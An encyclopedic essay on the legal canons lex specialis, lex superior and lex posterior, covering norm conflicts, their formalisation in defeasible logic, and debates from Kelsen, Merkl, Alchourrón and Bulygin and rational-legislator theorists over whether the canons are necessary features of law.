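# Lex specialis, lex superior and lex posterior as formal rules of norm precedence

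## Norm conflicts, the three canons and defeasible rules

Lex specialis, lex superior and lex posterior are three traditional rules for settling conflicts between laws. Under lex specialis, a more specific law prevails over a more general one; under lex superior, a law from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source; and under lex posterior, a newer law prevails over an older one. Lawyers have used these rules for centuries, and over the past few decades logicians and computer scientists have tried to state them precisely enough for a program to apply. Theorists still disagree about whether every legal system needs them or whether they are ordinary legal rules that a country could drop.

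In legal theory, a norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, usually under stated conditions. The three precedence rules are called canons.

### When two norms conflict

Legal theorists call it a norm conflict, or antinomy, when two norms apply to the same case and nobody can follow or apply both. Azevedo's *Uninormative conflicts in the general theory of normative conflicts* divides the usual definition into two requirements, that the norms' conditions overlap and that their effects are incompatible.

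The effects of two norms can clash in more than one way. If one norm obliges a person to do something and another obliges her not to do it, she will break one of them whatever she does. If one norm obliges homeowners to clear the snow and another permits them not to, a homeowner who clears it complies with both. But when a judge has to decide whether to fine a homeowner who didn't clear it, the two norms justify opposite rulings. Carpentier (2020), in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, counts this as a real conflict for that reason. He also includes obligations that exclude each other, such as a duty to paint every house entirely white and a duty to paint every house entirely blue.

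As for the overlap, Carpentier takes over a classification by the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who distinguished three shapes:

- **Both norms cover the same cases.** No vehicle may enter the park; every vehicle may enter the park.
- **One norm covers a part of the other's cases.** No vehicle may enter the park; an ambulance on duty may enter the park.
- **Each norm covers some cases that the other does not.** Drivers must stop at a red light; drivers must not stop in a military zone. A red light in the town centre raises no problem, and neither does a military road without lights. The norms collide only at a red light inside the zone.

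One norm is more specific than another when its conditions cover only part of the cases that the other covers, so lex specialis seems to apply only to the ambulance case, as Ross concluded. Carpentier thinks practice is messier. Suppose one norm punishes wilful killing with thirty years in prison, and another exempts from punishment anyone who commits a crime while suffering from a psychological disorder. Formally, these norms overlap only in part, like those in the red light and military zone case, because some killers have no disorder and some thieves do. Yet most lawyers readily treat the exemption as the special norm. They either assume an unstated general norm that whoever commits a crime is to be punished, or split the exemption into many small ones (disorder and murder, disorder and theft), each of which falls within a general offence. The type of conflict therefore depends partly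 on how the reader divides the text into norms.

### The three canons

Under *lex superior derogat legi inferiori*, a higher law prevails over a lower one. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a federal law prevailing over a conflicting state law.

*Lex posterior derogat legi priori* means that the later law prevails over the earlier one. If the norm that lets vehicles into the park dates from 1990 and the ban from 2005, the ban prevails.

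Under the canon *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, a special law prevails over a general one. Zorzetto (2012), in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation*, cites the Swedish criminal code, under which taking a life is murder and carries ten years or life in prison. Under the same code, a woman who kills her child at birth, or while childbirth has left her in a disturbed mental state or grave distress, faces at most six years for infanticide. Every infanticide also fits the description of murder, but the court applies the infanticide rule because it is more specific.

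The canons require different information. A judge needs to know who made each norm to apply lex superior and when it was made to apply lex posterior, but for lex specialis the wording may be enough. Logicians who study obligation have a stock example about table manners: do not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, do. Nobody knows who made these norms or in what order, so only lex specialis applies. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) uses the example to make this point.

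A special norm need not conflict with a general one, and Zorzetto complains that legal theorists tend to forget this. In Slovenia everyone has the right to use their own language before public authorities, and a more specific procedural rule lets the parties to a lawsuit use their own language at hearings. The procedural rule fills in the detail of the general right. But it conflicts with any rule that requires the national language in all court proceedings, and lex specialis can resolve that conflict. Zorzetto also finds that lawyers, especially in criminal law, invoke the canon where two norms are compatible, to stop both from applying to the same act.

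### What happens to the norm that loses

*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of software methods for checking that businesses comply with the law, reduces each canon to a one-line rule that selects norm A and discards norm B if A is more specific, newer, or from a superior authority. That is good enough for many programs, but "discard" can mean three different things.

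Suppose a city bans vehicles from the park, a driver pays a fine, and a court then holds that a stronger norm permits her to drive there. If the ban is **invalid**, the court or some other body can annul it, which removes it as if it had never been valid, and the driver may get her money back. If the ban is **repealed** (or abrogated), it loses force only for the future, so her fine stands but later drivers are not fined. The court may instead **not apply** the ban in the case before it. The ban then remains in force and can still apply to cases that the stronger norm does not cover.

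According to Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, theorists usually regard lex posterior as the mechanism of implied repeal. If the legislature enacts something incompatible with provision P without expressly repealing P, any court may conclude that P has been repealed. Lex superior, by contrast, commonly leads to annulment, a power that legal systems often reserve for specialised courts.

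European Union law offers a clear case of non-application. In *Amministrazione delle Finanze dello Stato v Simmenthal S.p.A* (1978), the Court of Justice held that national provisions that conflict with Community law become automatically inapplicable. In *Joined Cases C-10/97 to C-22/97* (1998), which arose from claims in Italian courts for refunds of a charge that Community law did not allow, the Court explained that incompatibility with Community law does not make a later national rule non-existent and only requires the national court to disapply it.

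Carpentier argues that every canon works this way. On his view, the canons tell judges which norm to apply, and judges need a further power, which only some legal systems grant, to strike a norm out of the system. His best evidence is what happens when the prevailing norm is later removed. If a 2005 statute conflicts with a 1990 statute and the legislature repeals the 2005 statute in 2015, the 1990 statute applies again without being re-enacted. Had the 1990 statute been repealed in 2005, it should have stayed repealed, because repealing a repeal does not ordinarily restore the old law. This argument seems strong wherever courts do revive the older statute, as Jeffrey Goldsworthy, a constitutional scholar whom Carpentier quotes, says they should in the United Kingdom. It is weaker against a legal system that chooses to treat the older statute as permanently repealed.

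### Defeasible rules

The canons are hard to apply to norms written in classical logic. Azevedo discusses a norm that obliges citizens to pay taxes and another that exempts the unemployed. In classical logic, "if someone is a citizen, she must pay" entails "if someone is a citizen and unemployed, she must pay", which contradicts the exemption. The exemption cannot limit the general norm because a classical conditional allows only the exceptions stated in it.

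One remedy is to weaken the "if" in a rule, making the rule defeasible, so that its conclusion holds unless stronger contrary information turns up. Logics with such rules are nonmonotonic, meaning that a conclusion already drawn may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. For example, we might conclude that Anna must pay because she is a citizen, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that she is also unemployed.

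Defeasible logic is one of the simpler systems of this kind. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its parts with examples about birds:

- **Facts** are beyond dispute: Tweety is an emu.
- **Strict rules**, written with →, admit no exception: emus are birds.
- **Defeasible rules**, written with ⇒, can lose to contrary evidence: birds typically fly.
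- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but never establish one. That an animal is heavy is a reason to hesitate before concluding that it flies, and no proof that it doesn't.
- **The superiority relation**, written >, is a stated ordering that settles which of two conflicting rules wins.

The defeasible rules that birds fly and that animals with a broken wing do not fly conflict when a bird has a broken wing. Without an ordering of the rules, the logic gives no conclusion about whether the bird flies. If the broken-wing rule is declared superior, it follows that the bird does not fly. The ordering must not be circular, since it makes no sense for two rules to each be superior to the other.

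The exact test for a defeasible conclusion *q* goes as follows. Either *q* follows from facts and strict rules alone, in which case the matter ends there, or all of these must hold:

1. The opposite, ¬*q*, does not follow from facts and strict rules.
2. Some rule for *q* applies, which means that all its conditions are themselves proved.
3. Every rule for ¬*q* either fails to apply or loses to a superior rule for *q* that does apply.

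Different rules supporting the same conclusion can defeat different opposing rules. A platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, then each reason against is outranked and the rules conclude that the platypus is a mammal.

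### A foreigner applies to join the army

Governatori and colleagues tell the story of Charlie, the son of an Italian, who lives in Italy as a foreigner and wants to enlist under Law 91 of 1992. The army rejects him, citing Article 51 of the Italian Constitution, and his lawyer, Bob, appeals. Both sides agree on the facts, the relevant norms and their interpretation. The army invokes lex superior, because a constitution outranks a statute. Bob invokes lex specialis, because Law 91 expressly covers foreigners who apply to join the army to obtain citizenship.

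The paper gives the story in prose. Taking Article 51 as the army uses it, as a bar on foreigners, the case needs three facts about Charlie (*foreigner*, *applies*, *seeks citizenship*) and two defeasible rules:

- *r*₁ (Article 51): foreigner, applies ⇒ ¬admit
- *r*₂ (Law 91): foreigner, applies, seeks citizenship ⇒ admit

With no ordering, the proof of *admit* fails. Step 1 is satisfied because there are no strict rules, and step 2 is satisfied because *r*₂ applies. Step 3 fails because the attacking rule *r*₁ also applies and no rule is superior to it. The proof of ¬*admit* fails in the same way, with the roles of the two rules swapped, so neither admission nor exclusion can be derived for Charlie.

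Under the army's ordering, *r*₁ > *r*₂, the logic yields ¬*admit*, because the only rule against ¬*admit* is *r*₂, and *r*₁ beats it. Changing only the ordering, to Bob's *r*₂ > *r*₁, yields *admit*.

The calculation works with either lawyer's ordering, or with any other that contains no circle. It would have run just as well if the army had argued that the shorter text should win. Governatori and colleagues prove that if a theory is consistent and some chain of its rules supports a conclusion without itself resting on a contradiction, then some ordering makes that conclusion provable, with every fact and rule left as it was. A lawyer can therefore first ask whether any reordering would win the case, and only then look for an argument to justify it. The answer is obvious with two rules but may not be with many, because the general problem of changing a conclusion by reordering the rules is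 NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Even a canon that everyone accepts may not settle which rule ranks higher. In a second example from the same paper, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis ask for medically assisted reproduction, which an Italian statute allows only in cases of sterility. The Italian judge uses lex superior to rank the statute above the standard medical practice of fifteen EU countries, because a practice is not a proper legal rule. The European Court of Human Rights reverses the ranking. According to the paper, it also relies on lex superior, because the competing rule counts as European law, with lex specialis in support. The paper simplifies the litigation, but the example correctly shows that two courts can use the same canon and disagree about the rank of one rule.

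So the ordering has to come from outside the proof procedure. The legislature may state that one norm prevails over another, or a programmer may enter the ordering by hand. The canons can also be written into the theory as rules, as *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* does with lex posterior and lex superior, so that the logic derives the ordering from dates and ranks. This leaves open why those rules should be in the theory and what to do when they conflict.

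Theorists have explained the canons in several ways. Some hold that they are necessary features of law. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whom Relac quotes, thought that without lex posterior no authority could change the law. Others read the canons as presumptions about the legislator. Trans-Lex's *Lex specialis-Principle*, an entry in an online collection of legal principles, rests the canon on the assumption that nobody means to enact a provision with no scope. Logicians have often treated specificity as a principle of inference, because a program can derive it from the rules themselves, whereas other preferences have to be added, as *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) points out. Lex superior looks more like an ordering of authority, since it ranks norms by the bodies that made them. Lex posterior can be understood as a rule of legal change that lets a legislature replace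 earlier law. International lawyers have treated lex specialis as a technique of interpretation, and the UN's International Law Commission has studied it as an aspect of legal reasoning. Careful drafting might also replace the canons altogether. This idea has some support in logic, since Antoniou and colleagues prove that every defeasible theory has an equivalent one with an empty superiority relation.

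## Are the canons necessary features of law or rules that a legal system may lack?

The dispute is mostly about lex posterior, because that canon seems most closely tied to a lawmaker's ability to make new law. Some theorists hold that logic requires the later norm to win, and others that the idea of a lawmaker requires it. Opponents of both views regard lex posterior as an ordinary legal rule, which a country may adopt, restrict or leave out.

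### The argument from consistency

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen defended the logical view in 1914. He was working on a "pure theory of law", with which he hoped to describe law as it is without judging how it ought to be. Relac quotes the central passage in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, and the argument comes to this:

1. The norms of a legal system form a unity, so two contradictory norms cannot both be valid in it.
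2. The nature of norms and the unity of the system require the later of two contradictory norms to be the valid one.
3. Therefore, when a later norm contradicts an earlier one in the same system, only the later norm is valid.

Kelsen knew that ordinary logic doesn't establish that a later norm prevails over an earlier one. When two statements contradict each other, either could be true, regardless of which was made last. He thought that norms follow a logical principle of their own, which favours the later norm.

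The problem is premise 2. Premise 1 only rules out both norms being valid, so a system in which the earlier norm always prevails satisfies it, as does one in which the two norms cancel each other out. Guarinoni (2006) makes a similar point about conflicts in general in *Derogación y después*, arguing that once we decide not to discard both norms, we still need a criterion for choosing which one to discard, and that the logical operation is the same whichever criterion we use.

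Critics also object that other canons often override lex posterior, which shouldn't happen to a law of logic. For example, a later statute doesn't override an earlier constitution. This objection is weaker, because Kelsen could have limited his principle to norms of equal rank, as he did in later work.

Kelsen's treatment of conflicts within a single statute, where neither norm is later, gives a better reason to doubt that lex posterior is necessary (Kraevsky, 2025, *Between holism and realism*). If one provision punishes everyone who steals and another exempts children under fourteen, Kelsen reads the exemption as an exception. If one provision punishes negligent harm and another exempts it from punishment, the official may apply either. If neither approach works, the lawmaker's words may be meaningless and create no norm. These solutions all keep the description of the law consistent without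 using dates, so consistency alone can't be what makes lex posterior necessary.

Legal theorists now widely reject the view that lex posterior is a logical principle, but lawyers still often call it one. Relac cites a 2022 decision of the Croatian Constitutional Court as an example.

### The argument from the power to make law

The conceptual view has more support today. Alchourrón and Bulygin, the Argentine legal philosophers mentioned earlier, start from the idea of competence, meaning a lawmaker's power to change which actions the law requires, forbids or permits. Their argument can be set out like this:

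1. A competent lawmaker can change the legal status of actions.
2. A new norm changes the status of an action only if it prevails over the old norm about that action.
3. Lex posterior is the rule that new norms prevail over old ones.
4. Therefore any legal system with a competent lawmaker contains lex posterior.

Suppose a city council permitted vehicles in the park in 1990 and banned them in 2005. If the ban doesn't prevail over the permission, the council seems to have changed nothing.

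The conclusion covers only systems that have a lawmaker. Vranes (2005), in *Lex Superior, Lex Specialis, Lex Posterior*, points out that societies that traced their "good old law" to nature or to God did not accept that newer law could alter it. This is a minor limitation, since all modern legal systems allow deliberate change.

The argument fails at premise 2. The council could first pass a norm repealing the 1990 permission and then pass the ban, so the ban and the permission would never conflict. Carpentier notes that a repealing norm doesn't conflict with the norm it removes in the way that a ban conflicts with a permission, so lex posterior isn't needed. The power to change the law therefore requires some means of repeal, but express repeal could be enough. Riccardo Guastini, an Italian legal theorist, has made this reply in recent years, and Relac adopts it.

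A defender could correctly answer that express repeal depends on time too, because a repeal can remove only norms that already exist. But that order of events doesn't determine which of two conflicting norms a court should apply when nobody has repealed either.

### Merkl's objection

Adolf Merkl, a student of Kelsen's in Vienna who published a study of lex posterior in 1918, was an early proponent of the view that the canon holds only where positive law, the law that people have actually made, provides for it. As Kucsko-Stadlmayer explains in *La contribución de Adolf Merkl a la teoría pura del derecho*, Merkl reasoned that every legal act, whether a statute, a judgment or an administrative decision, owes its existence to a higher norm that lays down how officials may create it. Their power to change or remove the act must also come from a higher norm, and without one the act stays as it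 is.

On this view, the earlier norm prevails by default, because it is already part of the legal system and a lawmaker without a power to amend has no authority to replace it. Merkl admitted that this was awkward in practice, because many legal systems regulate how lawmakers pass statutes but have few rules on how to change them. In those systems, lawyers have to find the power to amend by interpreting existing law.

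Vranes thinks Merkl chose the wrong default. He argues that once people regard law as something humans make, the power to make it includes the power to change it, within constitutional limits. On this view, lex posterior is shorthand for that power and needs no enactment, but it is not a law of logic, because its exact consequences differ between legal systems. He also notes that Merkl sometimes described lex posterior as a consequence of the power to amend and sometimes as a rule that positive law must contain.

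Vranes's default fits modern legislatures better than Merkl's, since few people would conclude from a constitution's silence that parliament can never amend a statute. But his argument has the same gap as Alchourrón and Bulygin's. The power to amend might be only a power to amend expressly, in which case it doesn't follow that a court may treat an older statute as displaced by a newer one that doesn't mention it.

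### The late Kelsen on conflict and derogation

Pelegrino da Silva (2019) notes that Merkl's influence on Kelsen extended to lex posterior, and in the 1920s Kelsen seems to have given up the idea that logic favours the later norm. He held on much longer to the idea that valid norms cannot conflict. As late as 1960 he called a conflict of norms just as meaningless as a logical contradiction, but he changed his mind in his 1962 essay *Derogation*.

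Kelsen came to hold that two conflicting norms can both be valid. Unlike two contradictory statements, one of which was false from the start, conflicting norms both remain in force until someone removes one of them. He compared them to two forces acting on one point in opposite directions.

Kelsen used "derogation" for a norm's function of ending another norm's validity. A derogating norm does only this and doesn't tell anyone how to behave. The 2005 ban is about vehicles, so it is not a derogating norm and can't remove the 1990 permission it conflicts with. Removing the permission requires a third norm, under which earlier norms lose their validity when later ones conflict with them. This is lex posterior, which Kelsen considered positive law even where no statute states it, because legislators take it for granted and courts act on it. Without such a norm, the conflict remains. A judge may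 still pick one of the two norms to decide a particular case, but both stay valid, and legal scholars can't resolve the conflict on the lawmaker's behalf.

What legislators take for granted is weak evidence for Kelsen's later view that lex posterior is not a necessary feature of law. If every legislature silently assumes the canon, it looks much like a necessary feature. The practice of courts is better evidence, because we can check whether a given country's courts follow the canon.

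Other philosophers criticised the new theory. Bruno Celano agreed with Kelsen that a conflict of norms is not a logical contradiction, but argued that the two are related. Kelsen's own definition of conflict, he said, relies on contradiction, because two norms conflict only when complying with both is logically impossible. Kraevsky replies that complying with both is sometimes only physically impossible, as when one norm requires you to mail a letter and another requires you to burn it. Even where Celano is right, his point does little to weaken Kelsen's theory, because a contradiction between two descriptions of behaviour doesn't show which norm is invalid, or that either is. J. W. Harris objected that genuine conflicts can't arise because modern legal systems have ways of resolving them. But judges would not need those methods if there were no conflicts to resolve.

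### What lex posterior does to the older norm

Carpentier accepts most of Kelsen's late theory but finds it unstable on derogation, because Kelsen left open how lex posterior removes the older norm. It might do so automatically when the newer norm takes effect, or it might give judges the power to repeal the older norm.

If the canons remove norms automatically, they can produce a contradiction when they disagree. Suppose one norm allows ambulances on duty into the park at all times and a later norm bans all vehicles at all times. Lex posterior would remove the ambulance permission, while lex specialis would remove the ban as far as it covers ambulances. Both norms would then be valid and invalid at once, which is a contradiction and not just a conflict between valid norms. If the canons only tell judges which norm to apply, the judge has two incompatible duties, which is unpleasant but possible.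 A legal system could avoid the contradiction by ranking the two canons, so the argument shows only that the canons can't remove norms automatically in every system that has them.

Carpentier also objects that automatic removal makes the new theory hardly different from the old one. If every legal system has lex posterior, and lex posterior always removes the older norm at once, then two conflicting norms never stay valid together long enough to matter.

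The other reading, on which judges repeal the older norm, is hard to apply to every legal system because, as Carpentier points out, only some let judges strike out a norm. Repeal is normally the lawmaker's task.

He does keep a small part of the necessity view, arguing that every legal system will have at least one rule for dealing with conflicts, since judges are bound to meet them and some rule will emerge, if only by custom. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the rule must be lex posterior.

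### Two legal systems without lex posterior

Relac sketches two alternatives. In one, courts apply **lex prior**, under which the earlier norm prevails. The council's 2005 ban would then have no effect on vehicles until the council expressly repealed the 1990 permission. The council could still change the law, but it would have to find and repeal every conflicting older norm, because any it missed would prevail over the new one. This would be inconvenient in a country with many statutes, but it is a workable way of making law.

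Lex prior already operates in a small part of British law. In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws set out the doctrine that statutes of constitutional importance are immune from implied repeal, and the Supreme Court has since endorsed it. If a later ordinary statute conflicts with one of them, courts are to disapply the later statute to the extent of the conflict. Carpentier uses this as further evidence against automatic removal, because on that view the later statute would lose its validity as soon as it came into existence, although Parliament had duly passed it. The doctrine also supports the contingency view by showing that courts can let the earlier norm win without depriving Parliament of its power to legislate.

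Relac's other system relies on referral to the legislature. A court that finds a conflict between an earlier and a later norm must ask the legislature to confirm expressly that it repeals the earlier one. This is an alternative to lex posterior only if the repeal takes effect through the legislature's answer. If the legislature merely confirmed a repeal that had already happened, lex posterior would already have resolved the conflict.

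With referral, a driver fined under the ban in 2006 would have to wait for the legislature's answer. The system would need another rule for her case if the legislature never replied or if its repeal applied only to the future. These gaps make referral less convenient than lex posterior, but lawmakers could fill them without adopting the canon.

Either system would be a counterexample to the claim that a competent lawmaker requires lex posterior. Relac still expects the debate to continue because defenders of the claim have kept refining it.

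### The canon in a formal model

A programmer who accepted Kelsen's 1914 argument could build lex posterior into the logic itself. In the defeasible logic described earlier, a rule would then override any conflicting rule with an earlier date, whatever else the theory contained. The program would work for many ordinary conflicts between statutes, but it couldn't represent a legal system that follows lex prior, under which the earlier rule prevails, unless someone entered false dates.

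If lex posterior is a contingent rule, it belongs among the norms that the logic reasons about. Take two rules about the park:

- *r*₁ (1990): vehicle ⇒ permitted
- *r*₂ (2005): vehicle ⇒ ¬permitted

Without an ordering, the logic keeps both rules and derives neither conclusion. This is close to the late Kelsen's picture of two valid norms in an unresolved conflict, except that he would let a judge choose one. We can then add a further rule about any two conflicting rules *x* and *y*, depending on the country:

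- **Lex posterior:** *x* is later than *y* ⇒ *x* > *y*
- **Lex prior:** *x* is later than *y* ⇒ *y* > *x*
- **Referral:** *x* is later than *y* ⇒ the court must refer *y* to the legislature

With lex posterior the program concludes that vehicles may not enter the park, and with lex prior that they may. With referral it reaches no conclusion about vehicles but derives the court's duty to refer the 1990 norm. To represent British law, the program needs lex posterior and a rule that outranks it and protects constitutional statutes. All of these cases require a logic of the kind mentioned earlier, which derives the superiority relation from rules.

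Logic also leaves choices open when a lawmaker repeals something expressly, as Alchourrón and Bulygin themselves showed. In a similar example that Guarinoni discusses, one norm lets hunters keep any animal that they may lawfully hunt, and another obliges them to hunt a certain species. Together these entail that hunters may keep animals of that species. If the legislature repeals this consequence, it will still follow until at least one of the two norms is removed or narrowed, and logic doesn't determine which. Guarinoni thinks that a formal account should allow for partial repeal, as legislators do when they repeal a norm only for certain cases. The right to keep the catch could then survive for every other species. That is a sensible solution, but someone still has to decide to limit the right to keep the catch and not the duty to hunt.

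## The canons as presumptions about a rational legislator

A judge who regards the canons as optional still needs a reason to follow them. A popular one is that the canons are good guesses about what the lawmaker wanted. Lawyers make these guesses by reading the law as if one person, whom legal theorists call the rational legislator, had made all of it. She knows the existing law, never wants two incompatible things at once, enacts nothing pointless and prefers means that fit her ends.

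### Nino and the Polish theorists

The Argentine philosopher of law Carlos Santiago Nino (1974), in *Consideraciones sobre la Dogmática Jurídica*, treated the rational legislator as a model that legal scholars rely on when they set out what the law is. He derived six rules of interpretation from it, which treat the legal order as free of contradictions, free of gaps, precise, dynamic, purposive and operative. "Operative" means that every norm has some application, and this rule matters most for lex specialis. Nino also discussed conflicts between the ideals behind the model.

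Polish theorists worked on the same idea. Ptak, who treats it as a presumption that lawyers use in interpretation, credits Leszek Nowak and Jerzy Wróblewski with elaborating it in the 1970s. Leszczyński (2022), in *On Theoretical Aspects of the Concept of Rational Lawmaker*, also gives a large role to Zygmunt Ziembiński, who pointed out in his 1972 textbook that legal scholars who mention "the lawmaker" usually mean someone to whom they attribute certain knowledge and values, rather than any particular person. They assume that this lawmaker adopts each provision for a purpose, doesn't demand the impossible, and avoids norms that flatly contradict each other or defeat each other's effects.

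Nowak's 1973 version is more exact. A lawmaker is rational if her knowledge is free of contradictions and includes its own logical consequences, and if her preferences are asymmetric (if she prefers A to B, she doesn't also prefer B to A) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Nowak separately described a perfect legislator, who also knows all the rules of the language she writes in, has the best knowledge that current science can justify, and holds morally right values.

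Leszczyński distinguishes the assumption that lawmakers are rational from advice to them. Wróblewski and others also built models of how a legislature should proceed: describe the social facts and the existing law, decide whether a new law is needed, set its aims, choose the means and predict the side effects. Judges may read statutes as though the legislature had followed every step, even if it ignored the advice.

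### Deriving lex posterior

The city council allowed vehicles in the park in 1990 and banned them in 2005. If one rational legislator made both norms, she can't now want both, because her preferences are asymmetric. She can't have forgotten the permission, because she knows the existing law. The obvious explanation is that she changed her mind, and the ban is the best evidence of her current view. A judge carrying out her will should therefore apply the ban.

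Nowak's four conditions don't fully support this natural explanation. They describe what someone knows and prefers at one time, so they don't determine whether the legislator of 1990 or of 2005 should count. Zorzetto (2016), in *La legge nel tempo*, a study of the Brazilian statute on how laws succeed one another, notes that where years separate two acts, an interpreter could in principle follow either lawmaker. Lawyers usually follow the later one, and she takes this as a sign that they prefer to let the law evolve. That preference seems good, since the people now subject to the law can hold only the present legislature to account, but this is a political reason and doesn't follow from the idea of rationality.

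Presuming that the legislator knows the existing law also causes trouble. A careful lawmaker who knew about the permission and wanted to end it would have repealed it expressly, so the conflict is itself evidence that the real lawmakers fell short of the model. Brazil's legislature seems to have planned for this. One statute, as amended in 2001, requires repeal clauses to list the laws they repeal. Another, which Zorzetto studies, provides that a later law repeals an earlier one incompatible with it. This covers cases where the drafters missed something.

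### Deriving lex specialis

The argument for lex specialis rests on the assumption that the legislator enacts nothing pointless. If a ban on vehicles in the park always prevails over a permission for ambulances on duty, the permission never applies, whereas if the permission prevails, the ban still covers every other vehicle. Only the second result gives both norms an effect, so a legislator who enacts nothing pointless must have intended it. Zorzetto puts the argument in general form, writing that special norms would remain a dead letter if judges always applied the general norm alone.

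The argument works only if the special norm lies wholly inside the general one. For two conflicting norms A and B, the possibilities are:

| Overlap | If A wins, B keeps | If B wins, A keeps | Non-redundancy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cover the same cases | nothing | nothing | neither |
| B lies wholly inside A | nothing | the cases outside B | B |
| Each covers some cases that the other does not | its other cases | its other cases | neither |

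The duty to stop at a red light and the ban on stopping in a military zone belong in the last row. Whichever norm prevails at a red light inside the zone, both still apply elsewhere. Some legal scholars call this pattern "reciprocal specialty". Zorzetto thinks this name is misleading because inclusion and partial overlap are different logical relations.

The same test can select an ordering in the defeasible logic described earlier. Write the two park norms as rules:

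- *r*₁: vehicle ⇒ ¬enter
- *r*₂: vehicle, ambulance on duty ⇒ enter

Whenever *r*₂ applies, *r*₁ applies too, so if *r*₁ > *r*₂, the program can never conclude "enter". If the rules are unordered, they block each other in every ambulance case, and *r*₂ again has no effect. Only *r*₂ > *r*₁ lets each rule establish its conclusion in some possible case. A program could therefore find the right ordering by trying all three options and rejecting any that leaves a rule without effect. For the red light and the military zone, all three options pass this test, so it doesn't determine the ordering.

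Even for the ambulance, the argument proves less than lawyers usually assume. It shows only that the special norm must prevail in some of the cases where the two norms overlap. If the ambulance norm prevailed only at night, it would still have a use. A judge should reject that reading because neither text distinguishes night from day, so the judge would be inventing the distinction.

The order of enactment also matters. A 1984 Brazilian decree gave federal police trainees 80 percent of a starting salary during their course, while a 1998 law gave candidates training for federal posts in general 50 percent. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held in 2010 that the special rule prevailed, so police trainees get 80 percent. Zorzetto uses the case to show how lex specialis keeps special norms from becoming useless, and she considers it irrelevant which norm came first because the overlap is the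 same either way. But the decree had already applied for about thirteen years when the 1998 law was enacted. If that law had displaced it, the decree would have become obsolete, but it would still have served a purpose during those years.

Non-redundancy gives an older special norm only weak support, and lex posterior already favours a newer one. The argument matters most when a legislature enacts both norms together, as in a single code. It is very strong there, because no sensible legislator would write an exception that could never apply. A judge defending the older decree would do better to argue that the 1998 legislator knew about it and left it alone. This relies on the legislator's silence, which also caused problems for the derivation of lex posterior.

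Legislatures sometimes give general rules priority over special ones. Zorzetto reads Article 2672 of the Italian Civil Code, on entries in the property registers, as letting the Code's general rules prevail over incompatible provisions in special statutes. A legislature can therefore knowingly leave a special provision without effect, perhaps because it values uniform registers more. This does not refute the presumption, because judges can set it aside when a statute requires it.

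### Why lex superior does not follow

One person's instructions can differ in date and scope but not in author. If Parliament and a city council count as one legislator, the fact that the council made a by-law gives a judge no reason to rank it below a statute. Suppose a statute of 2000 opens all parks to cyclists and a by-law of 2010 bans cyclists from one park. If one legislator had made both norms, we would conclude that she had added an exception, because the by-law is later and more specific. Under lex superior, however, the statute prevails.

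Lex posterior follows from the premise that a rational legislator's latest decision is the one that counts. A defender might say that she can also bind herself, as someone does who signs a contract to save money, and that a constitution could be a solemn decision she protects against her later moods. But this gives up the premise behind lex posterior, and she would need a separate reason for ranking some of her decisions above later ones.

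Delegation explains lex superior better than the presumption of a rational legislator does. A council can make by-laws only because a higher norm gives it the power, and if that power doesn't extend to contradicting statutes, a by-law that contradicts one exceeds it. This argument depends on the extent of the council's power and doesn't assume that anyone involved is rational. Delegation alone doesn't establish the limit on the council's power, though, since a legislature can authorise others to change its statutes, as the British Parliament sometimes does with ministers.

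Lawyers already limit the presumption in a way that fits this. Zorzetto, drawing on the Italian theorist Giovanni Tarello, describes them as assuming that a legislator avoids repeating herself within one level of the legal hierarchy. They do not infer that a statute must mean something new just because it repeats a clause of the constitution.

### Special in what respect?

In the derivation of lex specialis, a norm is special when it covers fewer cases. Zorzetto shows that lawyers use the word "special" more broadly. She locates specialty in the concepts that make up a norm, so a norm may be special in its conditions, its consequences or its modality (whether it obliges, forbids or permits).

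- **Conditions.** A rule about dogs is special in relation to an otherwise identical rule about animals.
- **Consequences.** One rule exempts people with a physical disability from military service, and another requires them to perform civilian service instead, according to their abilities. Both cover the same people, but the civilian service rule attaches a more particular consequence.
- **Modality.** One rule leaves parents free to have their children vaccinated, and another obliges them to. Zorzetto calls the duty special because whatever is obligatory must also be permitted.

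The non-redundancy argument concerns the cases a rule covers, so it applies only to specialty in the conditions. Her vaccination example also depends on how we read "free". If it means only that vaccination is permitted, the two rules are compatible. But most people would take it to mean that parents may also refuse. The rules then conflict, but they cover exactly the same parents, so neither has more specific conditions than the other.

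Even if we compare only the conditions for applying two norms, which one counts as special can depend on the reader. Brazil's penal code punishes breaking into a home with violence. We can regard this as a special form of trespass, distinguished by the violence, or as a special form of coercion, distinguished by the home. Both readings are logically sound. Zorzetto concludes that disputes about specialty usually come from interpreters' assumptions, seldom stated, about how to classify the law. Presuming a rational legislator helps little here, because a perfectly consistent legislator could have classified the offence either way.

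### Redundancy without conflict

A special norm that agrees with the general one can look pointless, as when one rule permits play and another permits football. If we assumed that a legislator never enacts anything pointless, we would have to look for a difference between the two rules, perhaps that the first doesn't cover ball games, and this would create a conflict that the texts don't contain.

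Zorzetto's example of signs along park lanes for cyclists and runners suggests a better answer. Some signs ban dogs, and some ban dogs on a short leash. The sensible reading is that dogs are banned whatever the leash, since cyclists can trip over leashes as well as dogs. A reader who expects no repetition might wrongly infer from the second sign that dogs on a long leash are allowed. The special rule repeats the general one, but it serves a purpose because it settles a doubt about the general rule. A legislator who enacts nothing pointless may therefore still repeat herself. The argument about ambulances still holds, because a norm that permits what another forbids can't be a clarification of it.

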